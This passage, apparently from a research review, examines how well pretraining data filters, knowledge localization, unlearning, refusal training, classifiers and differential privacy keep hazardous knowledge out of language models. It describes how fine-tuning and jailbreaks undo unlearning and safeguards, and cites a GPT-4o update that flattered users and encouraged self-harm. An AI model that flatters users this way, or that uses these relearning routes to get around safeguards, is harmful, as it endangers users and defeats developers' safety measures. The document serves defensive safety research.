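If the Orlebeck leaflet is the only document that gives the dough's resting time, a filter with 99% recall has a 1% chance of missing it. If 50 documents give the resting time, the chance that at least one gets through is about 39%, although on average only 0.5 documents do. The table gives this chance for other cases, with the average number of missed documents in parentheses.

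| Documents that state the fact | Filter recall 90% | Filter recall 99% | Filter recall 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% (0.1) | 1% (0.01) | 0.1% (0.001) |
| 50 | 99.5% (5) | 39% (0.5) | 5% (0.05) |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% (100) | over 99.9% (10) | 63% (1) |

Developers can reach a filter recall of 99% by accepting more false positives. The medical filter in *DETER* reached this recall on a test set, but more than half of the documents it flagged were not medical. At the threshold that best balanced false positives against missed documents, it would have missed 15% of the medical documents.

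The model may not learn from a document that the filter misses. Lu and Zhang's small web-text model mostly needed 10 to 100 exposures to recall a fact. With 50 documents, each seen once, and a filter recall of 99%, the chance that ten or more get through is less than one in ten billion. But if the developer trains for four epochs and adds two rewrites of each document, a single missed document supplies 12 exposures. The chance of reaching the lower end of that range is then roughly 39%, the chance that at least one document gets through.

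The filter recall a developer needs therefore depends on how many exposures the model needs to learn a fact. Suppose that 50 documents state a fact, each one the filter misses counts as one exposure, and the developer will accept at most a 1% chance that the model learns the fact. A recall of 92% is enough if learning takes ten exposures, but the filter needs a recall of about 99.98% if learning takes only one.

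### When misses cluster

A real filter's mistakes are correlated. A classifier gives identical copies of a page the same score, so it removes all of them or none. If the 50 documents are identical copies, the chance that any get through falls from 39% to 1%, but if one gets through, all 50 do. Removing duplicates helps, although it often misses near-copies.

A filter can also be worse at catching one type of document. Suppose that 98% of hazardous documents are scientific papers, which the filter always catches, and the other 2% are forum posts, of which it catches half. Its overall recall is 99%, but a fact that appears only in 50 forum posts gets through about 25 times, which is often enough for a small model to start recalling it. A developer who knows only the overall figure cannot tell which facts are at risk.

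No published study seems to have measured how much a real pretraining filter's misses cluster. Most experiments with imperfect labels introduce errors at random. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) contrasts the random label noise in earlier work with the systematic blind spots of its own monitors. Blind spots are also hard to notice. *DETER* cautions that it used the same classifier to filter the training data and sort some of the test data, so both may contain the same errors.

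### Filtering tokens instead of documents

A filter that classifies whole documents is likely to miss hazardous passages inside mostly harmless ones. Rathi and Radford measured how common such mixtures are in FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, using medicine as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. They counted virology and immunology as medicine but not public health or psychiatry. Only about 23% of the documents contained no medical tokens. Their document filter flagged 18% of documents, so most pages with some medical text would have stayed in the training data. About half of the tokens in the flagged documents were not medical, so the filter would also have removed a lot of harmless text.

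They therefore tried removing individual tokens. To label example tokens, they used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into features that people can often interpret. They labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated several medical features, then extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated at least one such feature. They then trained a small classifier on these labels. It processes the text in both directions, because the words after "virus" may show whether the passage is about medicine or computer security.

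They applied the classifier's labels in two ways. With loss masking, the model reads the medical tokens but does not learn to predict them. With removal, a placeholder also replaces those tokens, so the model cannot read them either.

Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, increasing the amount of text with model size. They expressed the effect of filtering as a compute slowdown:

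compute slowdown = compute used to train the filtered model ÷ compute an unfiltered model needs to reach the same loss on medical text

For the largest models, the slowdown was about 30-fold with document filtering and more than 7,000-fold with token removal. Both kinds of filtering became more effective as models grew.

These figures are ratios of training compute, not of how much medicine the models knew. In this kind of training, compute grows roughly with the square of the number of parameters, so a slowdown of 30 means that the filtered 1.8-billion-parameter model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model with 330 million parameters. For token removal, the equivalent unfiltered model would have about 22 million parameters. That is smaller than any model in the main series, so the figure of 7,000 seems to depend on extending the curve beyond the measured range.

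Other tests also showed a large effect. After further training to answer questions, the filtered models scored near chance on two medical exams, with little or no loss in other subjects. In written answers to common health questions, the models trained with token filtering were correct at most about a tenth as often as the unfiltered model. Document filtering had a milder effect. When asked how adults get botulism, the document-filtered model correctly mentioned contaminated food but got the details wrong, while the model trained with loss masking attributed the disease to bullying, peer pressure and social media.

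Token filtering also did less damage to neighbouring subjects. Rathi and Radford varied how much text they removed from the training data of 521-million-parameter models, and at the same medical loss, token filtering gave a lower loss on biology than document filtering. This is an advantage for a developer worried about a few dangerous lines on an ordinary page, provided the classifier detects those lines.

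### Training on deliberately wrong labels

Rathi and Radford also tested how much labelling errors matter. They started with their best classifier, which agreed with their reference labels 89% of the time, and flipped a random share of its decisions. If a is the classifier's accuracy and f is the share flipped, the total error rate is:

error = 1 − a(1 − f) − f(1 − a)

Flipping 10% of the filter's decisions raises its error rate from 11% to about 19%. The researchers trained a series of models with up to 521 million parameters at each level of error. When there were few errors to begin with, even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective, so a nearly perfect filter may be considerably worse than a perfect one. Further errors mattered less once there were already many.

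However, random flips scatter leaked medical tokens across the whole dataset, so the model trains on fragments of almost every topic. A document filter that misses a page leaks a complete passage about one topic, which could affect average medical loss less but teach a particular fact much better.

A developer can partly compensate for a poor classifier by lowering its threshold, which removes more medical text but also more harmless text. Rathi and Radford found that, given enough pretraining compute, this brought models closer to the ideal of knowing little medicine and much else. It also worsened performance overall. The largest models in this test again had 521 million parameters.

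Because reliable labels may be scarce for hazardous subjects, they also tested whether a larger classifier trained on labels from a small, weak one could outperform it. The larger classifier did better at labeling tokens but worse at labeling documents. Developers who have only rough labels may therefore get better results by filtering tokens than by filtering whole documents, although medical vocabulary is probably easier to recognize than the difference between safe and dangerous virology.

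In another experiment, the researchers began filtering only after 40% of training, which made filtering about ten times less effective. This result is compatible with Hubble, in which the finished model had not memorized passages inserted only in the first quarter of training. Those passages were isolated, whereas Rathi and Radford's models trained on an entire subject before filtering began. Later text on biology and health policy probably also reinforced some of what they learned.

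### Whether larger models could learn from the few that get through

The trend towards more effective filtering continues in somewhat larger models. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, trained models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters, using virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp as restricted subjects. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened with size. The researchers suspect that small models improve on any subject mainly by learning how language works, which other text can teach them, while larger models learn more that is specific to the subject, which filtered models miss.

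Rathi and Radford caution that this trend could reverse. Sufficiently large models might acquire dangerous capabilities from "a small number of samples that slip through filtering", or from a few examples found through web search. In that case, filtering would work better as models grew, up to some size, and then start to fail. Rathi and Radford would still filter, because a model without the background knowledge would have to reason at length about a dangerous task, giving a monitoring system more text in which to spot the problem.

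Exposure experiments give this concern some support. In Hubble, the larger model needed fewer copies of a text to recognize it. Larger models also usually train on more text, so at the same filter recall they would train on more missed documents.

But the additional text gives the model more time to forget each document. Chang and colleagues did not find that a model gains more from each exposure later in pretraining. A filtered model may also lack the background knowledge that would make it easy to learn a detail the filter missed.

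Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Data Filtering* that larger models need increasingly accurate filters. They infer this from the experiment in which about 250 poisoned documents were enough to affect models of very different sizes. The inference is weaker for technical knowledge than for simple triggers.

The scaling trends describe average performance on a subject, so they do not rule out the danger. A model can predict virology papers poorly overall and still remember one decisive detail from a document the filter missed. Detecting this would require testing the model on the contents of the missed documents, which neither scaling study did.

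### Confining knowledge to removable parameters

If a filter will inevitably miss some documents, a developer can try to control where in the model their contents end up. This approach, called knowledge localization, builds on gradient routing, a 2024 method that uses the label on each piece of training text to determine which parameters that text can change.

Shilov and colleagues developed a version called Selective Gradient Masking. They reserve a small part of the network for the unwanted subject and divide the training text into three groups.

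| Label on the text | Parameters the model uses | Parameters that training changes |
|---|---|---|
| Unwanted subject | All | Only the reserved ones |
| Clearly safe | All except the reserved ones | All except the reserved ones |
| Uncertain or unlabelled | All | All |

Setting the reserved parameters to zero after training should delete the unwanted knowledge and leave the rest. During training, the model processes clearly safe text without using those parameters, which prepares it to work once they are gone.

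Missed documents fall into the third group, so they can change any parameter. The method still offers some protection because of an effect called absorption. Once the reserved parameters have specialized in a subject, further text on that subject mainly changes those parameters, even without a label. Shilov and colleagues found evidence of this in the gradients, where unlabelled text on the unwanted subject produced much larger relative changes in the reserved parameters than other text did.

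To measure how much knowledge still escapes, they trained models on children's stories in English and Spanish and tried to remove the Spanish. They deliberately left some of the Spanish stories unlabelled. For comparison, they trained ordinary models on the English stories plus varying amounts of Spanish. They then defined:

leakage = Spanish tokens that would give an ordinary model the same loss on Spanish ÷ unlabelled Spanish tokens used in training

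When 20% of the Spanish text was unlabelled, the model trained on 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens. After the researchers deleted the reserved parameters, it predicted Spanish as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. Leakage is the ratio of these two numbers, about 0.7%. With ordinary filtering it is 100% by definition, because the model learns from missed text in the usual way. In this test, leaving 20% of the Spanish unlabelled left the model about as good at Spanish as a filter that missed 0.13% of it would have.

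Leakage in the largest model (64 million parameters) stayed between 0.5% and 2% even when up to 40% of the Spanish was unlabelled. It was higher in smaller models, down to 8 million parameters. If that trend continued, localization would work better in larger models, where a few missed documents are most worrying. But the models tested were tiny, and Spanish is much easier to separate from English than dangerous biology is from ordinary biology.

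The researchers ran a more realistic test in which they tried to remove knowledge of biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. They used Wikipedia's automatic topic labels, so biology in articles on other subjects went unlabelled. At any given level of general knowledge, their method left the model worse at predicting biology than filtering did. An ordinary model could have reached the same general performance with about 5% less training compute.

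Roland and colleagues tested a related method on their four restricted subjects with an 800-million-parameter model, leaving half of the training data unlabelled. Each model's score was the fraction of its training that an unfiltered model needed to reach the same loss. On the restricted subjects, the score was 0.85 with filtering and 0.60 with their method. A filter that misses half of a subject's text therefore achieves little. Even a perfectly filtered model learns enough from other text to predict a virology paper to some extent, so the 0.60 does not mean that 60% of the knowledge escaped.

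Absorption probably depends on the missed documents resembling the labelled ones. If a filter labels scientific papers but misses every forum post, the reserved parameters may be less likely to absorb the posts. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that no one has directly confirmed that absorption explains their result. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* studies systematic blind spots in larger models, with up to 32 billion parameters. However, it adds the removable parts after pretraining, so it does not show what would happen to facts from missed pretraining documents.

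*DETER* instead uses the removed documents as negative examples. After every 50 ordinary updates, the training program makes one update that lowers the probability of medical text. Missed documents are not among the negative examples, so these updates can counteract them only if the effect spreads to similar text. The effect did spread to medical articles and exam questions outside the training data, but the researchers did not test how well the method works with different numbers of missed documents. Flagging harmless documents by mistake also does more damage than it would with filtering alone, because the program may train the model against their contents.

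### Why one filtered model recovered so quickly

One result in *DETER* seems to suggest that very little text can undo the effect of a filter. The largest model trained with filtering alone, which had 1.03 billion parameters, was fine-tuned on text from PubMed, a collection of biomedical articles. After about 100,000 tokens, or about fifty passages of 2,048 tokens, it predicted such articles as well as the unfiltered model did. By contrast, the filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues had not caught up with unfiltered ones after 305 million tokens.

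| Study | Model size | Removed subject | Test of recovery | Fine-tuning tokens on the subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *DETER* | 1.03 billion | Medicine | Loss on PubMed articles | 0.10 million |
| Shilov and colleagues | 254 million | Biology | Loss on Wikipedia biology articles | 85 to 92 million |
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion | Biology related to weapons | Accuracy on WMDP | Not recovered after 305 million |

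The choice of test probably explains much of the difference. Each update in *DETER* used 40,960 tokens, so 0.10 million tokens is only two or three updates, far too few to learn much medicine. The filtered model's loss on PubMed text was also only 0.21 higher than the unfiltered model's, so it already gave a typical token about 81% as much probability. Both models had trained on educational web pages rather than this collection of articles, so a few updates could have closed the gap by teaching the filtered model the style and common vocabulary of medical papers.

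The exam results support this explanation. The researchers also measured the loss on correct answers to medical questions once each model had caught up on PubMed. They report this for their three smaller model sizes, and filtering still affected the loss in all three. The 521-million-parameter model had become better at predicting medical articles but not at answering medical questions. Its loss on correct answers was 1.37 higher than the unfiltered model's before fine-tuning and 1.54 higher afterwards.

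Tests based on loss do not always show such fast recovery. Shilov and colleagues also used one, but their filtered models needed at least 85 million biology tokens to match the unfiltered model, equivalent to about 60% of the removed text. The unfiltered model had a large advantage because it had trained on about 137 million tokens of Wikipedia biology and was tested on more articles of the same kind.

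The two studies also filtered out different subjects. Medicine overlaps with much of the text that the *DETER* filter would have kept, such as articles on nutrition, public health and general biology. The weapons-related biology that O'Brien and colleagues removed is more specialized, so the remaining text may have taught their models less about it. Scale could also matter. O'Brien and colleagues trained their models on 550 billion tokens, compared with about 21 billion for the largest model in *DETER*, so their unfiltered model may have learned more, leaving a filtered model with more to recover.

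No study has varied the test, the subject and the model size separately, so it is unclear how much each contributes. Details of the method matter too. At 1.8 billion parameters, Rathi and Radford's results imply that undoing token removal took almost nine times as many tokens as undoing document filtering. In *DETER*, at 1.03 billion parameters, it took about twice as many, even though both studies fine-tuned on PubMed and measured loss on medical articles.

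Fifty passages used for fine-tuning differ from fifty missed documents scattered through pretraining. In *DETER*, the passages filled entire batches at the end of training, and the researchers chose the learning rate that made recovery fastest.

### The missing experiment

Researchers could test this directly by removing a subject as completely as possible from a dataset, adding back 0, 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 documents about it, and training a separate model on each version. They would then ask each model questions about facts in those documents and check whether it could use them. Repeating this at several model sizes, up to the largest that companies now train, would show whether bigger models can learn the facts from fewer documents.

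No one has published such an experiment at frontier scale. Shilov and colleagues come closest in design. They trained comparison models on different amounts of restored text, but those models had at most 64 million parameters, and the researchers measured loss on Spanish rather than recall of facts. Hubble varied the number of copies in the training data of models with up to 8 billion parameters, but did not remove the surrounding subject first. *DETER* and the work of Rathi and Radford used realistic filters in models with up to 1.8 billion parameters, but neither varied the number of whole documents that got through.

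The experiment would also need to vary how closely the missed documents are related, because a model might learn a procedure from ten descriptions of it but gain no usable knowledge from ten documents on different topics.

The main obstacle is compute, because every version of the dataset requires a new pretraining run. Researchers could use less by adding the documents to a partly trained filtered model and continuing to train it, much as Chang and colleagues did with invented passages. They would have to train long enough to measure forgetting, and the results might not apply to documents that appear early in training.

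## Unlearning, refusal training and differential privacy

If a filter misses a hazardous document, a developer has other ways to limit the harm. Unlearning is meant to remove the knowledge from the trained model, refusal training and classifiers are meant to stop the model from passing it on, and differential privacy limits how much any one training example can change the model. Only differential privacy works equally well whether or not anyone noticed the document, but it makes the model much less capable.

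### How unlearning works

One widely tested method is Representation Misdirection for Unlearning, or RMU, which Li and colleagues introduced along with the WMDP benchmark. As Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, describe it, the developer supplies a "forget set" of texts about the unwanted subject and a "retain set" of texts the model should still handle well. Further training then minimizes the sum of two quantities:

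L = L_misdirect + L_preserve

L_misdirect and L_preserve are both measured on activations, the numbers that a model's layers pass to one another as it processes text. L_misdirect is small when activations on the forget set point in a random direction, and L_preserve is small when activations on the retain set stay close to the original model's. Training therefore disrupts how the model processes the unwanted subject and leaves the rest mostly unchanged.

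A simpler method, gradient difference, works on the ordinary training loss instead:

L = −L_forget + L_retain

The minus sign means training makes the model worse at predicting the forget set, while the second term keeps it good at predicting the retain set.

### Why unlearning needs examples

Both formulas require the developer to supply a forget set. If nobody knew that the Orlebeck leaflet was in the training data, the forget set will not contain it, and unlearning can help only if its effect spreads from the texts in the set to similar ones.

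*We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun et al., 2026) separates two goals that researchers often confuse. Untraining removes the influence of particular examples, and ideally produces the model that would have resulted from training without them. Unlearning, in the paper's narrower sense, starts from a few examples and removes the whole subject they represent. Only unlearning could address a document that nobody has identified, but a partial set of examples does not determine what the subject is. Three texts about rye dough could represent Orlebeck baking, rye bread or baking in general.

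In *Confess What You Know*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested how far forgetting spreads. They took a model that had learned ten facts about each of 20 invented authors and used gradient ascent, which raises the loss on the facts to be forgotten, to remove five of the ten. The average probability of the correct answer fell from 0.995 to 0.312 for those five facts. It fell to 0.624 for the other five facts about the same authors and to 0.658 for facts about other invented authors, so the drop for the other five came from general damage to the model.

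A developer might respond by listing every fact that a missed document could have contained. Kim and colleagues tried something similar by expanding the forget set with facts that the model had never learned. The added facts became only slightly less probable, but the probability of correct answers about other authors fell to 0.412. They instead propose building the forget set by repeatedly prompting the model about a subject and keeping the answers it gives consistently. This method is attractive for unnoticed documents because it doesn't require access to the training data, but it would miss a fact that the model stores too weakly to output.

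Unlearning spread further in other experiments. In *UIPE* (2025), gradient ascent on one set of facts also reduced a model's knowledge of related facts, although that reduction levelled off before the end of unlearning. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) found that RMU worked better than gradient difference when the forget set covered the right subject but not necessarily the facts in the test. The method and how closely the facts are related probably both matter, so a developer cannot assume that unlearning virology in general will remove a particular detail that is not in the forget set.

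Research on corrupted training data roughly indicates how many bad examples a developer needs to find. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (2024) manipulated 1% of the data used to train classification models, then identified 80% of the manipulated examples. Even retraining from scratch without the identified examples did not remove the harmful effect. One unlearning method removed a simple planted trigger when only 10% of the manipulated examples were identified, but it failed completely on a different kind of manipulation. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) reports that existing methods degrade rapidly once the identified share falls below 80%. As in the poisoning experiment by Souly and colleagues, a result about triggers may not apply to facts.

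The examples used for unlearning do not have to be complete. *LLM Unlearning on Noisy Forget Sets* (2025) found that unlearning still worked with parts of each text masked, but clearly got worse once the masking passed a threshold. Good examples are scarce, however. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) calls the shortage a bottleneck and notes that the existing biology and cybersecurity collections are mostly harmless text.

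Finding the missed document later helps, but the document alone may not be enough to undo its influence. In *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization*, Radić, Singhal and Sanyal (2026) studied methods that receive only the trained model and the examples to remove. They prove that, for some training methods, different datasets can produce the same model even though removing the same examples from each should result in very different models. Suppose two datasets contain the leaflet, but only one also contains a second page with Orlebeck's founding date, and both produce the same model. After the leaflet's removal, the model should still be able to give the date only if the second page was in its training data. No procedure given only the model and the leaflet can determine whether it was.

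### Whether the knowledge is gone

A model that stops giving an answer may still have it stored. Deeb and Roger therefore propose a strict standard. Let Y be the correct answer to a question that nobody could guess, θ the model's parameters and U the unlearning method. The method has removed the answer only if

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where I is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. In other words, if settlers had founded Orlebeck in 1684 instead of 1683, the parameters after unlearning should look no different.

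Nobody can compute this directly for a large model, so Deeb and Roger used an indirect test. They applied unlearning to a set of unrelated facts, fine-tuned the model on four-fifths of them, and asked about the remaining fifth. Since the facts were unrelated, learning some could not teach the model the others. Any improvement on the remaining facts had to come from knowledge still in the parameters. They measured:

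recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after fine-tuning ÷ accuracy of the original model after the same fine-tuning

They tested RMU, gradient difference and training on wrong answers, mainly with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. For facts learned in pretraining, the recovery rate was above 88% with every method. Some of that comes from guessing, because the questions had four options. If the original model scored 60%, a model that had lost all the knowledge and was guessing would still have a recovery rate of about 42%. The measured rates were far higher, so most of the knowledge had only become harder to reach. On questions about the years of historical events, much of the lost accuracy came back even after unlearning strong enough to ruin the model's performance on facts it was supposed to keep.

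Invented birthdays that the model had learned through fine-tuning were an exception. With two of the three methods, the recovery rate was below 35%, not much better than guessing. Experiments that plant facts by fine-tuning may therefore make unlearning look more permanent than it would be for a document from pretraining.

Verbatim memorization also survives unlearning. Huang and colleagues tested a 125-million-parameter model that had memorized a set of 50-token passages. After unlearning by gradient ascent or by fine-tuning a small part of the network, the model could still reproduce 22% of the passages in full from the original prompts. With slightly altered prompts, the share rose to 56%. Part of the rise may come from counting the best result from about 1,000 prompt variations per passage, but the passages were clearly still in the model. Disabling selected neurons worked better, although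 the model often produced repetitive nonsense afterwards.

Hubble allows a more precise test because it includes a comparison model that is identical except that it was never trained on the inserted texts. Wei and colleagues took book passages and biographies that their 8-billion-parameter model had seen 256 times, and tried to make it forget half of them and keep the rest. They tested RMU and two other methods with many settings. None reduced the model's memory of the first half to the comparison model's level without also damaging its memory of the second. The results were similar when they used the second half as the retain set, which should have protected it.

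All three studies tested unlearning on knowledge that the model had learned well. None shows how unlearning affects knowledge learned weakly from a document seen once, which might be easier to erase or too weak to target.

### Stronger methods since 2025

Most recent work tries to make unlearning harder to reverse, which matters most for open-weight models. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) notes that even fine-tuning on harmless, unrelated tasks can restore unlearned knowledge. Its method leaves a model with markedly lower accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions after an attempt to recover the knowledge.

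*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) tests unlearning on the biology questions, where guessing among four options gives 25% accuracy. After a standard unlearning method, the model's accuracy was 26%, but fine-tuning on 60 examples raised it to 63%. With an added "immunization" step, accuracy after fine-tuning was 36%. The paper reports these results as one minus accuracy. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations* reports that changing only the activations specific to the unwanted facts made unlearning over 30 times as robust as earlier methods on WMDP.

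Improvements like these depend on how hard the tester tries to undo them. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) tested several well-known methods on the biology questions, including some designed to resist recovery. With enough adjustments to the fine-tuning process, the model relearned the material under every method.

Lee and colleagues found a likely reason for this weakness. They trained a 100-million-parameter model on English and Korean, and a second one on English alone. They then fine-tuned the bilingual model until its outputs almost perfectly matched those of the English-only model, including on Korean text. It still relearned Korean much faster than the English-only model learned it. A new model with random parameters, trained to match the same outputs, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only one. The bilingual model's parameters must therefore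 have retained something from its earlier training that did not show in its outputs.

Their solution is to unlearn first and then distil, which means training a second model to imitate the first one's outputs. To save compute, they start the second model from a damaged copy of the first:

starting parameters = (1 − α) × unlearned parameters + α × β × random noise

A higher α destroys more of the original model, which makes the knowledge harder to recover but the model slower to repair. At the strongest setting, the model was as robust as one retrained on perfectly filtered data, and the method used 60% to 80% of the compute and needed labels for only 0.01% of the data. The method worked less well on WMDP. It made a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model more resistant to relearning, but MMLU accuracy dropped by almost 5%, and some other methods offered a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect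 that they distilled too briefly, on text equal to only 0.015% of the original training data.

Distillation still requires examples of what to unlearn. The second model learns from the first model's outputs, so it could learn a fact that unlearning with the forget set did not suppress. The risk is probably greatest if the distillation text includes the document missing from the forget set, because the first model may assign high probability to the document's details in that context.

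How RMU compares with filtering depends on the model to which it is applied. In the 1.8-billion-parameter models of Rathi and Radford, undoing RMU took about two-thirds as much fine-tuning text as undoing document filtering, and one-thirteenth as much as undoing token removal. RMU was easier to undo in larger models, and this trend was steeper than for filtering. In *DETER*, RMU took about 1.5 times as much text to undo as filtering at 1 billion parameters, but *DETER* applied RMU to a model already trained on filtered data, so the result reflects both safeguards. Actively suppressing the subject throughout pretraining was about 14 times as hard to undo as RMU.

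### Refusal training and classifiers

In refusal training, a model learns from harmful requests paired with polite refusals. A classifier is a separate program that checks the user's request, the model's answer or the model's internal activity, and blocks anything that looks dangerous. Both have an advantage over unlearning because they respond to what a user asks for or what the model produces, so it does not matter which document the knowledge came from or whether anyone noticed that document.

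However, someone still has to recognize the request or the answer as dangerous. Refusal training covers the kinds of request its designers thought of. If the missed document contains a danger they did not know about, a question about it may look harmless. A classifier built from the same definition of hazardous text as the pretraining filter could also miss the same material. No study described here measures how often that happens.

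Refusal training leaves the knowledge in the model. Rathi and Radford point out that users can get around it by fine-tuning the model or with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards. They add that people have also jailbroken classifiers with few resources.

How much these weaknesses matter depends on who controls the model. A company that serves a model through its own website or API can run classifiers on every exchange, check who its customers are and ban those who misuse the model. It can also correct mistakes. Casper and colleagues cite an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which OpenAI withdrew after outsiders found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. If a company discovers that its model learned something dangerous from a missed document, it can quickly add a classifier for that subject without retraining the model.

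These safeguards do not work reliably for an open-weight model. Users can switch off an external classifier, and people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight language models specifically to disable their safeguards. Developers also cannot recall copies that people have downloaded. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had over 3 million downloads a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. They conclude that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only hope to make the process laborious.

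Rathi and Radford tested whether filtering makes refusal training harder, as it could if a model that knows nothing about a subject may not recognize questions about it. They trained their 1.8-billion-parameter models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones. The model trained with token removal refused new health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, and did not refuse noticeably more ordinary ones. The model trained with loss masking refused health questions slightly less often than the unfiltered model. The document-filtered model did much worse, because it refused ordinary questions almost as often as health questions.

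Rathi and Radford think the models learn to separate familiar text from unfamiliar text, which is easier than judging whether a request is harmful. The filtered models could tell medical text from other text almost as well as the unfiltered one, but had trouble distinguishing neurology from infectious disease. A developer who removes several subjects may therefore be unable to set different rules for each.

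If, as this explanation suggests, a model refuses partly because a subject is unfamiliar, a missed document could make part of that subject familiar enough for the model to answer. A single document would probably have a tiny effect, but no one has tested this.

### A limit on what one example can do

Differential privacy takes a different approach, because it limits the influence of every training example without anyone having to decide which ones are dangerous. Consider two datasets, D and D′, that differ in a single example. A training method M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set R of possible finished models,

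Pr[M(D) ∈ R] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ R] + δ

The probabilities come from random choices during training. A smaller ε (epsilon) means that adding or removing one example changes the probabilities less. δ (delta) is a small allowance for cases where the limit set by ε fails.

Differentially private training computes a separate gradient for each example and shortens any that exceeds a set length, so no single example can move the parameters very far. It then adds random noise to the combined gradient, which hides much of what any one example contributed.

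*VaultGemma* (2025) describes a Google model with 1 billion parameters, the largest open-weight language model trained from the start with differential privacy at the time of its release. Its guarantee has ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, so one training example can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e², or about 7.4, plus the negligible δ.

Suppose the leaflet is a single training example, and that training without it would have a 0.1% chance of producing a model that says Orlebeck dough rests for nine hours. Training with the leaflet can raise that chance to at most 0.74%. This limit applies even if nobody noticed the document, and however someone later questions or fine-tunes the model, as long as they do not use the leaflet itself. The guarantee is weaker for details that are easier to guess. If the model would have had a 10% chance of guessing the answer without the leaflet,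 the limit is 74%, which offers little protection.

Triantafillou and colleagues describe a formal standard for untraining that uses the same inequality as differential privacy to compare a model after examples are removed with one retrained without them. A differentially private model already meets that standard for any single example, without any removal step.

### What the VaultGemma guarantee covers

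VaultGemma's privacy guarantee applies to each sequence of 1,024 tokens rather than to a whole document. The developers packed short documents together and split long ones, so a long paper could fill several sequences, each with its own guarantee. The leaflet might fit in one sequence or be split across two.

The guarantee already accounts for repeated use of the same sequence. The model trained for 100,000 updates on batches of about 518,000 sequences. If it drew on its whole 13-trillion-token dataset, it would have used each sequence about four times on average. The guarantee does not account for separate copies of a sequence, because it treats them as unrelated. The developers created such copies by sampling some documents up to seven times, though fewer than three times for most sources.

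If k sequences state the same fact, applying the inequality once for each gives

Pr[M(D) ∈ R] ≤ e^(kε) × Pr[M(D′) ∈ R] + δ × (e^(kε) − 1) ÷ (e^ε − 1)

where D′ now lacks all k of them. The multiplier grows exponentially. The table shows the highest chance that VaultGemma's guarantee allows for two starting chances.

| Sequences that state the fact | Multiplier | Starting from 1 in 1,000 | Starting from 1 in a million |
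|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.4 | 0.74% | 0.0007% |
| 2 | 55 | 5.5% | 0.005% |
| 3 | 403 | 40% | 0.04% |
| 4 | 2,981 | Almost no limit | 0.3% |
| 7 | 1.2 million | Almost no limit | Almost no limit |

These are worst cases, and a real model would probably learn much less. When the developers prompted VaultGemma with the openings of about a million training passages, they detected no memorization, even when they allowed for small differences from the original text. All the earlier Gemma models showed some memorization. However, the test only checked whether the model reproduced the next 50 tokens, so it would miss facts restated in different words. A few copies of a hazardous document make the formal guarantee nearly useless, so removing duplicates matters even more with differential privacy than without it.

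Differentially private training greatly reduces performance, especially on factual knowledge. VaultGemma scored 11.2% on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, compared with 39.8% for Gemma 3 1B, a similar-sized model trained in the ordinary way. On HellaSwag it scored 39.1%, compared with 61.0%. Some of the gap may reflect Gemma 3's newer design, but VaultGemma's developers judge it roughly comparable to ordinary models from about five years earlier, such as GPT-2. A loss of factual knowledge is expected, because the method treats details that appear only once the same way whether they are dangerous or useful.

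Differential privacy also does not stop a model from learning a hazardous subject from thousands of documents. Using it only in fine-tuning would take less compute, but would leave all the pretraining data unprotected.

### Filtering or later safeguards

One argument for relying on later safeguards is that they are easier to change. A developer can change a classifier quickly, but Casper and colleagues warn that one who finds a mistake in a filter after months of training may have to train the model again. Filtering can also require labels. Lee and colleagues argue that labelling an entire pretraining dataset is often infeasible, although O'Brien and colleagues filtered theirs with few resources.

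Filtering also removes useful knowledge. Much of what helps an attacker break into a computer system also helps a defender protect it, and Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can limit attackers without also limiting defenders. A company that keeps the knowledge in its model can give verified researchers access to it and refuse everyone else. This is a strong argument against filtering out dual-use subjects when the model stays under the company's control.

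For open-weight models, refusal training and classifiers offer little protection against a determined user, and unlearning has repeatedly proved reversible. The models in *Deep Ignorance*, whose pretraining data was filtered, resisted fine-tuning far better than models with safeguards added after pretraining. Filtering also works when nobody can tell that a request is dangerous, because the model has less hazardous knowledge to reveal. It still helps when a company hosts the model itself, by limiting the damage if someone gets past the classifiers or steals the parameters.

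The safeguards fail in different ways, so a developer can benefit from combining them. If a filter misses a document, a classifier may still block an answer that draws on it. Knowledge localization can also contain some of what a filter misses, if the missed text resembles labelled examples. The table compares how the main safeguards deal with a document the developer knows about, a document nobody noticed, and a fact that several documents repeat.

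| Safeguard | Known document | Unnoticed document | Fact repeated in several documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | Keeps it out of training | No direct effect, though removing the rest of the subject may make it less useful | Removes most copies, but the few it misses can add up |
| Unlearning | Suppresses the knowledge, usually reversibly | Helps only if the effect spreads from similar examples | Can suppress the fact if the examples cover it, usually reversibly |
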